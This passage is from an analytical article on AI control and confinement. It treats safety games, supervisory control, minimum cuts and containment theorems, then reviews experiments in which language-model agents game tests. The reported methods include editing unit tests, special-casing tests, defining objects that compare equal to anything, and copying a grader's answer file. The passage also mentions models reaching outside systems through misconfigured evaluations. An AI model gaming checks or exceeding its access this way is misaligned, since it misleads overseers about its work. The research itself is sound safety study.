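For confinement, a designer can add a bonus to the reward for O. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of three alternatives is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of alternatives, but only slowly.

### Removing one arrow

All these probabilities concern what the agent favours. Removing the arrow from H to C makes a breach impossible under any reward, yet the measures from earlier sections barely register the change:

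| | Original | 97 outcomes added | Arrow from H to C then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States reachable from S | 6 | 103 | 102 |
| Two-step empowerment from S, bits | 2.00 | 6.66 | 6.64 |
| POWER at H, uniform rewards | 0.7500 | 0.9901 | 0.9900 |
| Chance that disobeying the order to switch off is best | 75% | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that entering C is best | 25% | 1% | 0 |
| Can the agent enter C? | Yes | Yes | No |

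As with individual power, removing the arrow from H to any other outcome, instead of the arrow to C, would give the same first four rows but leave C reachable. So no threshold on those four numbers could separate the safe version from the unsafe ones. Calculating the four numbers doesn't require specifying which state is forbidden, while the last row depends only on that choice and the arrows.

### Safety games

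If the agent makes all the choices, breadth-first search can answer the question in the last row of the table. But others often make some of them. For example, a person may have to approve a purchase, or a filter may decide which messages go out. A safety game models this by assigning each state to either the agent or an enforcer, and whoever owns the current state picks the next arrow. The enforcer wins if play never enters the forbidden set.

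We can work out who wins by building a list of losing states:

1. Start with the forbidden states.
2. Add every state of the agent's that has at least one arrow to a state on the list.
3. Add every state of the enforcer's whose arrows *all* lead to states on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing to add.

The agent can force a breach from any state on the list, but from any other state the enforcer can prevent one forever by always choosing an arrow to a state off the list. The work of computing the list grows in proportion to the number of states and arrows.

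In the six-state example, if the agent owns both S and H, the list grows from C to H and then to S, so the agent can break the rule. If the enforcer owns H, the list stops at C and the rule holds. Adding 97 harmless outcomes changes neither result.

Now suppose the agent can move from B to C. B joins the list, so the enforcer at H also has to keep the agent out of B, even though the rule permits B. If the agent can also move from A to C, all three moves from H lead to listed states, and the enforcer can't uphold the rule. Adding one move from H to an unlisted state would let the enforcer uphold it, and adding another 96 wouldn't change that result.

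Whether the confinement constraint holds depends on who owns S. An agent that owns S can disobey the constraint whether there are three outcomes beyond H or a hundred.

If the environment involves chance, the cautious approach is to assume the agent chooses the random outcomes. This treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a certain one. The alternative is to calculate the highest probability of a breach that the agent can achieve against the enforcer's best play.

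When the enforcer is the only player, like a driver trying to avoid a wall, the states from which at least one course of action stays within the constraint forever form the *viability kernel*. A car ten metres from the wall and heading towards it at 100 kilometres per hour is already outside the kernel, because it can no longer avoid a crash. Monitoring only for violations would detect the problem too late to prevent it.

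### Events that a supervisor cannot disable

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a similar test for factories and other machines that move from one event to the next. Their supervisor watches the machine and can disable only some events, which they call controllable. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) describes a machine that its user can start, operate and stop, but that may also break. A specification that requires the machine never to break is not controllable, because the user cannot stop it from breaking.

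The condition for a supervisor to exist, as *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete-event Systems* (2018) states it, is

*K̄*Σ_u ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

*K̄* contains the permitted sequences of events and all their beginnings, Σ_u contains the uncontrollable events, and *L* contains every sequence the machine can produce. The formula means that if the machine can produce a permitted beginning followed by an uncontrollable event, the resulting sequence must also be permitted.

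In the six-state example, a specification that rules out C meets the condition if the supervisor can disable the move from H to C. Otherwise the specification fails, because an agent that reaches H by a permitted move can go on to C. The supervisor can then adopt a stricter specification and disable the move from S to H, but this also rules out A and B. If it can't disable that move either, no supervisor can keep the agent out of C.

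A second condition applies when the supervisor cannot observe every event. According to *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), a supervisor can then produce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if the specification is controllable and observable. A specification is observable, roughly, if the supervisor never has to make different decisions after histories it cannot tell apart. Suppose a rule allows the agent to enter C if and only if a manager has approved, but the supervisor has no record of approvals. The supervisor cannot enforce that rule exactly, although it could still ban C altogether.

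A supervisor that can only enable and disable events may be unable to enforce "switch off when told to". Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, point out that Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor has this limit, since the machine selects among the enabled events. If the agent can wait at S, disabling the move to H leaves it waiting there, still switched on. Reniers and Cai therefore let the supervisor force certain events, and forced events can pre-empt uncontrollable ones. If shutdown is forcible, the supervisor can switch the agent off even when it cannot disable the move to H.

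### How many blocks it takes

An enforcer that would lose the game may be able to change the graph instead, by locking doors or revoking passwords. The number of arrows it must remove equals the largest number of routes to the forbidden set that have no arrows in common. This is Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927.

The easier half of the theorem is that if 100 routes have no arrows in common, the enforcer needs at least 100 blocks, because no single block can close two of them. The harder half is that if at most 100 such separate routes can be chosen, 100 blocks are enough to close every route, however many overlapping routes there are. Algorithms find this maximum by adding routes one at a time and rerouting earlier ones to make room. Once no more can be added, they can also identify a smallest set of arrows to block.

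In the original six-state example, one block is enough to keep the agent out of C, on either the arrow from S to H or the arrow from H to C. If the agent can move freely among A, B and C, blocking the arrow from S to H is still enough, but it also makes A and B unreachable. To keep A and B reachable, the enforcer has to let the agent reach H and stop it from going on to C. The agent can go from H to C directly, through A, or through B, so the enforcer needs three blocks, one on each arrow into C.

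A weighted version, the max-flow min-cut theorem, takes such preferences into account. The enforcer gives each arrow a weight, with a very high one for any arrow it wants to keep, and looks for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal enforces the constraint. In a large environment, that total therefore depends on what else people want the agent to do there.

The extra 97 outcomes add no routes to C if the agent can never leave them. But if the agent can move to C from each of them, and from A and B, there are 100 separate routes from H to C. Richness therefore makes an exclusion constraint harder to enforce only when the added options create separate routes to the forbidden state.

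To confine the agent, the enforcer must block every exit from the permitted states. After an order at S, the only exit is the arrow to H, whatever lies beyond H. Random rewards give the agent more reason to break this constraint than any other in this example, yet enforcing it takes only one block. It would take 100 blocks if the agent could go directly from S to each of the 100 other outcomes.

### Blocks that fail

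Real blocks sometimes fail. Suppose the enforcer puts one block on each of the 100 routes to C, and each block fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all the blocks hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one route is open 63% of the time. With 69 routes, the chance of an open route is already just over one half. To reduce that chance to 1% with 100 routes, the enforcer would need blocks that fail about one time in 10,000.

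An open route leads to a breach only if the agent finds it. An agent that tries one route at random gets through 1% of the time, while one that can test them all gets through 63% of the time. A set of blocks that looks very reliable with a clumsy agent can therefore fail with a thorough one.

The calculation changes if failures are related. One software bug might disable every block at once. If the 100 blocks always fail together, all the routes are open 1% of the time and none are open otherwise. A maintenance schedule could instead take down exactly one block at a time, so that some route is always open. If each block fails 1% of the time, the chance that some route is open can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

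Correlation between a block and its backup, by contrast, raises the chance that some route is open. With two independent blocks on every route, both blocks on a given route fail one time in 10,000, and some route is open 1% of the time. If the second block fails whenever the first does, that chance returns to 63%. An enforcer that buys both blocks from the same supplier may therefore gain little protection from the second.

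### Requisite variety

A guard who responds to each attempt as it happens needs enough different responses. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, studied this with a game that amounts to a one-move safety game. A player called D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. The regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet.

Ashby first considers tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, each outcome appears at most *c* times in the whole table. R has to end up with one entry from each of the *r* rows, so it cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than *r*/*c* different ones. With nine rows and three columns, for example, at least three outcomes remain. Taking logarithms gives the law of requisite variety:

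*V*_O ≥ *V*_D − *V*_R,

where *V*_O, *V*_D and *V*_R are the logarithms of the number of outcomes, disturbances and responses.

The same argument shows that confining play to one outcome is much harder for such a guard than excluding one. Take a table with 100 rows in which every column contains the same 100 outcomes in a different order. R needs 100 columns to hold play to one permitted outcome, because each column supplies that outcome in only one row. Two columns are enough to avoid one forbidden outcome, provided it is in a different row in each. R uses the first column except in the row where it would give the forbidden outcome, and uses the second column there.

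However, most regulators do not face such unhelpful tables. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. The first drinks only sherry or wine, the second only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. He can satisfy any of them with gin and sherry, because sherry suits two of the guests. If each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, Ashby's limit becomes

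*V*_O ≥ *V*_D − log *k* − *V*_R.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns about a popular version of the law that omits the extra term and requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Its counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly.

Ashby compares a tortoise, whose shell stops many kinds of blow without any response, with a fencer who has to parry each thrust. A locked door is like the shell, since one lock can defeat a hundred ways of trying the handle. A moderator who has to answer each trick with a different countermeasure is more like the fencer, and in that case the richness of the agent's options matters. If R always plays the same column, D's one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes D can produce. When no outcome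 repeats in a column, that number is also the variety R must cancel to hold play to a single outcome.

### Information about the system

Having the right response is no use to an enforcer that doesn't know when to use it. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on what a controller can do with the information it has. They measure control by how much it reduces the entropy of the system's state, and prove that

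Δ*H*_closed ≤ Δ*H*_open + *I*(*X*; *C*).

Δ*H*_open is the largest reduction in the system's entropy, or uncertainty, that a controller can achieve without measuring the system's state. Δ*H*_closed is the reduction it achieves when it measures the state first. Δ*H*_closed can exceed Δ*H*_open by at most *I*(*X*; *C*), the mutual information between the state and the controller, so each bit the controller gathers can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

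Their example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller cannot make the position any more predictable. If it looks, it gains 1 bit of information and can make sure the switch is off, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty. A button that turns the switch off from either position would remove the same uncertainty without the controller looking, just as the tortoise's shell works without any information.

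Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy. A controller that always steers the agent into C removes all the uncertainty but breaks the rule. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, does not cover controllers that have memory or can learn, which it leaves to future work.

### The data-rate theorem

Some systems drift out of bounds unless someone keeps correcting them, so the enforcer needs a steady supply of information. Suppose a quantity *x* has to stay between −1/2 and 1/2, and at each step it changes according to

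*x′* = 4*x* + *u*,

where the controller chooses *u*. A sensor can measure *x* exactly but has to send its reading to the controller over a channel that carries a limited number of bits per step.

All values of *x* that produce the same message get the same *u*. The system multiplies the distance between any two of these values by 4, and *u* shifts them both equally. They can all stay within the permitted interval of length 1 only if they started within 1/4 of each other. The sensor therefore has to distinguish at least four parts of the interval, which takes 2 bits.

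Two bits are also enough. The sensor reports which quarter contains *x*, and the controller responds with 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, from the lowest quarter to the highest. If *x* is in the lowest quarter, for instance, 4*x* lies between −2 and −1, and adding 1.5 brings it back between −1/2 and 1/2.

With 1 bit per step, ten steps allow 1,024 possible message sequences. Each sequence fixes the controller's ten choices, and those choices can keep *x* in bounds only for starting points within an interval 1/4^10 wide. All the sequences together therefore cover at most 1 in 1,024 of the starting points, whatever rule the controller uses.

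Invariance entropy generalises this calculation. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) defines it by counting sequences of control choices. Let *r*(*n*) be the smallest number of *n*-step sequences such that, from every starting point in the permitted set, at least one keeps the system inside the set. Invariance entropy is the long-run value of log₂ *r*(*n*)/*n*. In the example, *r*(*n*) is 4^*n*, so the invariance entropy is 2 bits per step. This resembles the growth rate of route counts, but it counts the responses an enforcer needs instead of the routes open to an agent.

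*Invariance entropy for a class of partially hyperbolic sets* (Kawan and Da Silva, 2017) describes invariance entropy as the smallest data rate above which a controller can keep a system within a given set over a noiseless channel. The idea grew out of work by Nair and colleagues, whose "topological feedback entropy" gives the data rate needed in discrete time. Colonius and Kawan later introduced invariance entropy for continuous time, and the two quantities coincide. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) extends the result to systems with uncertain behaviour, which is closer to the problem of constraining an agent.

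The required data rate depends on how fast the system escapes, so a large system can be easy to control. For several independent variables like *x*, the total rate is the sum of log₂ of the growth factors greater than 1. If one variable quadruples at each step, another doubles and a thousand others halve, the controller needs 3 bits per step. The thousand shrinking variables make the state space much larger but don't add to the required rate.

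A rule that a system must never leave a set can also require a higher data rate than a rule that it must stay close to the set, even very close. Whether the two rates are always equal when the exact rate is finite was an open question for more than fifteen years. Yao (2026), in *Invariance Entropy in the Dust*, constructed a system for which they differ.

### Containment and computability

A program can always work out from a finite list of states and arrows who wins a safety game and how many blocks the enforcer needs. The answers hold only for that list, so a route missing from it may still be open. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program could do the equivalent for a superintelligent machine.

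The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program that runs some computation *T* and then harms people, so it does harm if and only if *T* stops. A checker that could determine whether any given program is harmful could solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

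To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but believe such restrictions would make a machine useless for problems like epidemics and poverty.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied the next month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns *arbitrary* programs. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with proof in mind. Designers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and CSER sees no reason why a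 system would need them to surpass people at the tasks people face.

The theorem also uses an unusually strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a guard to stop a program when it would do harm and let it run otherwise, and they prove that no guard can get both right every time. The proof does not rule out a guard that sometimes stops harmless programs, and one that stops everything is easy to write and perfectly safe. The difficulty is finding a cautious guard that still lets the machine do useful work, and computability theory does not settle how much such a guard could allow.

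In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems that are certain to stop. If such a system takes inputs of *L* bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^*L* of them. But a text of only 100 characters at 8 bits each has 2^800 possible inputs, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as the system produces it and replacing any bad one with a harmless default. This works only if somebody can write a function that recognises a bad output.

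They warn that loops can undo the guarantee. A language model that produces at most a fixed number of words will always stop, but an agent that keeps calling the model may not. Even if each output is approved separately, a long series of them may be unacceptable. Their remedy is to force the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This is a confinement constraint, and it needs a mechanism like the circuit breaker to enforce it.

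In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that considering only finite systems does not fully avoid the problem of unverifiability. He agrees that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system, but the search may take too long to be practical, as it does for chess. No algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite systems. Someone who deploys a single system doesn't need that stronger guarantee, unless the system can rewrite itself into another.

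Gumbau Mezquita therefore also considers programs that modify themselves. He proves that, for a broad class of modifications, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether the next one will preserve a safety property. Like Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, this result still allows checks that err on the side of caution. For example, a designer could require the system to prove that each modification is safe, and reject any modification that lacks a proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts such schemes among the available containment strategies, but each strategy has a drawback. Here, the system would have to give up every safe improvement that it could not prove safe.

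## Experiments on agents whose options were widened or narrowed

An experimenter can test whether a richness measure predicts rule-breaking by changing an agent's options and counting how often it breaks a fixed rule. The exact tests for a known model show only whether a breach is possible, not whether the agent commits one.

A fair test needs four things:

1. The same agent, with the same goal, in every version of the environment.
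2. A change in richness, with a number that the experimenter calculates before the agent starts.
3. A constraint that stays the same throughout.
4. A violation rate, from enough runs to tell the versions apart.

The last requirement takes many runs to meet. If an agent breaks a rule in one run in a thousand, an experimenter who watches 275 runs has about a 76% chance of seeing no breach.

The first is hard to meet because a change in options usually changes other things too. Suppose an experimenter adds 97 rooms beyond H in the six-state example, and the agent then enters C less often. It may prefer one of the new rooms, or it may have got lost. Skill matters because an agent can only use a route it has found. Task difficulty matters because a shortcut becomes more attractive when the honest method takes longer, even if the number of shortcuts stays the same. Motive matters too, because if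 the agent's reward is highest at A, its violation rate may stay at zero however many routes to C the experimenter adds.

### Bigger networks and finer controls

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how a more powerful agent exploits a faulty reward. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a true reward, which describes what the designers want, and one or more proxy rewards, which leave something out or give something the wrong weight. They trained agents on nine proxies and scored the agents on the true rewards.

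They define "optimization power" as the range of policies that the agent can effectively search. This is close to a definition of richness from the agent's side, but they never calculate it. They varied four things that should affect it:

| What increased | Simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 | All four | True reward fell for five of the nine proxies |
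| Length of training | Riverraid | True reward rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | Proxy reward stayed about the same, true reward fell |
| Accuracy of the agent's observations | COVID-19 | Proxy reward stayed about the same, true reward fell slightly |

For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a few cars that had to merge onto a highway. The true reward was for short commutes, and the proxy was for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

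The smaller networks could also have stopped their cars, so the environment was equally rich for all of them. The behaviour changed because the larger networks found a better way to score. A measure of the environment alone would not have predicted this change.

The experiment on precision comes closer to changing the agent's options. Pan and colleagues rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed unit, then made the unit smaller. Halving the unit roughly doubles the number of settings, which adds at most about 1 bit per car to the agent's one-step empowerment. An experimenter could therefore have plotted the true reward against a richness measure. However, the agents at different precisions were trained separately, so they differed in more than their options. The experiment also measured only changes in the true reward and had no rule that an agent could break.

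### Access to the tests

Experimenters can widen or narrow a coding agent's options without changing the agent itself, by changing its file permissions or tools. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave eight language models programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. They took ordinary tasks, each with a written specification and unit tests (short programs that check whether the code works), and changed the tests to contradict the specification. For instance, a function that should return 4 according to the specification might have to return 5 to pass, or both 4 and 5.

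The instructions required the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were flawed. Any pass therefore counted as cheating, and nobody had to judge the agent's intent.

GPT-5 was tested on 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained puzzles, each in two versions. When a single test was wrong, it cheated on 76% of the repairs and 2.9% of the puzzles. The repairs offered a richer environment, with many files and a full set of tools, while on the puzzles the agent could only submit code. But the two sets also differed in subject matter and in how hard they were to understand, so the gap can't be attributed to the environment alone.

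The comparisons within the repair tasks are more informative. The percentages below come from the version in which two tests contradict each other.

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to near zero |
| Make the tests read-only | Fell, especially for models that cheat by editing tests |
| Add special-purpose tools to a plain command line | Rose |
| Let the agent resubmit after a failure | Rose from 33% to 38%, averaged over the models |
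| Loosen the instructions | Rose from 54% to 66% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a human | Fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Hiding the tests worked best against cheating, but it also made the models worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that decline but only stopped models from editing them. This blocked the main method of the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, which edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. Besides editing tests, they wrote code that recognised a particular test, defined objects that counted as equal to anything, and kept track of earlier calls so that the same call could return two different results. These other methods still work when the tests are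 read-only.

Zhong and colleagues enforced the read-only condition by undoing any edits to the tests before scoring. An agent that edited the tests anyway would have broken its instructions but not been counted as cheating. The measured drop therefore covers only successful cheating, and attempts may have fallen less.

The result for tools is hard to explain by counting reachable states. An agent with a command line can already edit files and run programs, so a text editor and a Python tool make this easier but add little to what the agent can reach. Cheating still rose when agents had these tools. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models had mostly trained with such tools and were therefore more inclined to cheat when they had them. On the puzzles, where the simple set-up had no command line, the full tools raised cheating for most models, but not for o3.

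Cheating fell when the agent was given the additional option to stop and ask for a human. This fits the earlier calculation, in which adding permitted outcomes made the forbidden one less likely to be best. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, since asking for a human ended the run and left the agent no further chances to cheat.

### Closing shortcuts

In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent can succeed only by cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks they could complete honestly, such as analysing logs, processing data and speeding up a program. By default, grading scripts and related files were in folders the agent could open, as is common practice.

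One task was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them. That took two steps. Thaman then tried four ways of closing such shortcuts, first separately and then together:

| Set-up | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Default | 6.5% |
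| Random file names or markers | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Stricter grading with protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed 83.2% of tasks in the default set-up and 82.8% with all four protections, so closing the shortcuts did little or no harm to honest work. Each protection used alone left more than half of the exploits in place, as we would expect if there were several separate routes. The absolute rates should be read with some caution, because Thaman describes 6.5% as an average over all models and tasks, but the 13 rates the paper lists separately average 4.6%.

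Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which kept the same opportunities to cheat but raised the typical length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions, so the number of shortcuts was not the only influence. The rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a rise as small as the second could be chance. The harder versions also had more files and decoys, and therefore more states. The longer honest solution seems a likelier explanation than the larger number of states, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

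The choice of agent made a larger difference than any of these changes. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly by reinforcement learning. On the same tasks, V3 used an exploit 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Any measure of what the environment makes possible would be the same for both models.

Longer tasks add another confounder because they give the agent more chances to exploit the task. When Thaman joined steps into chains, 8.1% of five-step chains contained an exploit on average. A constant rate of about 1.7% per step would produce that figure, but not the sharp rise Thaman found between four steps and five. Thaman attributes the rise to the fifth step being the first graded on hidden data, which meant the agent could no longer check its own work.

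### Hiding the answer in a larger filesystem

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games and automatically recorded when an agent used them. In one experiment, they gave five models a simulated filesystem and made three games harder in five stages. Each game had an exploitable bug in its code and a file containing the solution. In most combinations of model and game, the share of runs in which the model used a shortcut rose at each stage.

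The paper does not calculate the richness of the games, but the rules of the games are enough to work out which way it changed:

| Game | How the researchers made it harder | Effect on richness, by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle, a word-guessing game | Reduced the guesses from 6 to 2 | Fewer possible sequences of guesses |
| Tower of Hanoi | Increased the discs from 3 to 7 | Reachable arrangements rose from 27 to 2,187 |
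| 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game | Increased the shuffling from 5 moves to 50 | No change in reachable arrangements |

Hacking generally increased across the three games, although richness fell in one, rose in another and stayed the same in the third. Difficulty predicted hacking better than richness did in these games. Testing only the Tower of Hanoi would have been misleading, because difficulty and the number of arrangements rise together in that game.

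*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite effect of difficulty, with more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible if the effect of difficulty depends on whether an honest solution exists. A harder honest solution gives the agent more reason to look for a shortcut. When there is no honest solution, the agent has that reason on every task, and an easier task mainly helps it understand the code well enough to cheat.

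In another experiment, Roth and colleagues kept Wordle the same but hid the solution file more thoroughly at each level. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At later levels, the file sat among decoys, then deeper in the folders, then in a much denser filesystem, and finally was encrypted with the key stored elsewhere. The team ran each model 30 times at each level. Hacking fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never at any other level.

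The denser filesystem had more places to go and more files to read, so a count of reachable states would have risen while violations fell. The agent could reach the solution at every level, but its chance of coming across it changed.

The constraint in these games was partly unstated. Reading the solution file counted as a hack, but the standard Wordle prompt did not forbid opening files. When the researchers explicitly banned hacking, all five models hacked less, but some hacking remained.

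None of these four studies calculated a formal richness measure beforehand. Pan and colleagues defined a related quantity without computing it, and the other three changed permissions, tools, files or tasks without quantifying the agent's options. Song and colleagues did estimate empowerment for language-model agents with EELMA, but they compared it mainly with reward and did not test whether it predicted rule-breaking. The four studies show that closing particular shortcuts reduces cheating, but they do not test whether empowerment, POWER or a count of routes would have predicted the size of the reduction.

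### A circuit that became a radio

Even a well-designed test of this kind would use a number calculated from somebody's description of the environment. Such a description can miss a lot, as the evolved circuit mentioned in the first section shows (Bird and Layzell, 2002, *The evolved radio and its implications*).

Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. So he supplied ten transistors and no capacitors, on a board whose programmable switches could connect the transistors in any combination. A computer searched for good switch settings with a genetic algorithm. It built each candidate circuit on the real board, scored its output, and combined the settings of the better circuits to produce new candidates.

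Random connections between transistors almost never oscillate, so at first the candidates would all have scored about the same. Layzell solved this by also rewarding a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The scoring system sampled each output for only 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

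A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as the aerial, and an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. The designers had intended the tracks and switches only to connect the transistors. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high when someone held a hand nearby, then fell if the person was earthed.

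Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as an electrical path to zero volts. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again only after the computer reset the switches in the original order, whether or not the iron was on.

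A simulation would probably have missed all this. When the researchers simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that the problem is general, because whoever writes a simulation has to decide which parts of the world to include and how each one affects the agent's sensors, which limits the possible interactions in advance. A simulated circuit could not have become a radio receiver unless someone had included radio waves in the simulation.

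### What a missing route does to a measure

Developers still misjudge what their agents can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that misconfigured tests, which the company believed were offline, gave its Claude models internet access and let them reach the systems of three real organisations.

Each measure is calculated from a model, so how far we can trust it depends on what the model leaves out. If the agent makes all the choices and the model's only fault is that some arrows are missing, the model can underestimate but not overestimate the number of blocks needed to keep the agent out of C, the number of reachable states, empowerment and POWER. Any such error makes the agent look more limited than it is.

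With the radio, the model was instead wrong about what some of the switch settings would do. The designers' list of settings was complete, so a count of the agent's options would have been correct. To predict the settings' effects, the model would have needed to include the state of the room: whether a computer was running nearby, whether the soldering iron was plugged in, and where people were holding their hands.
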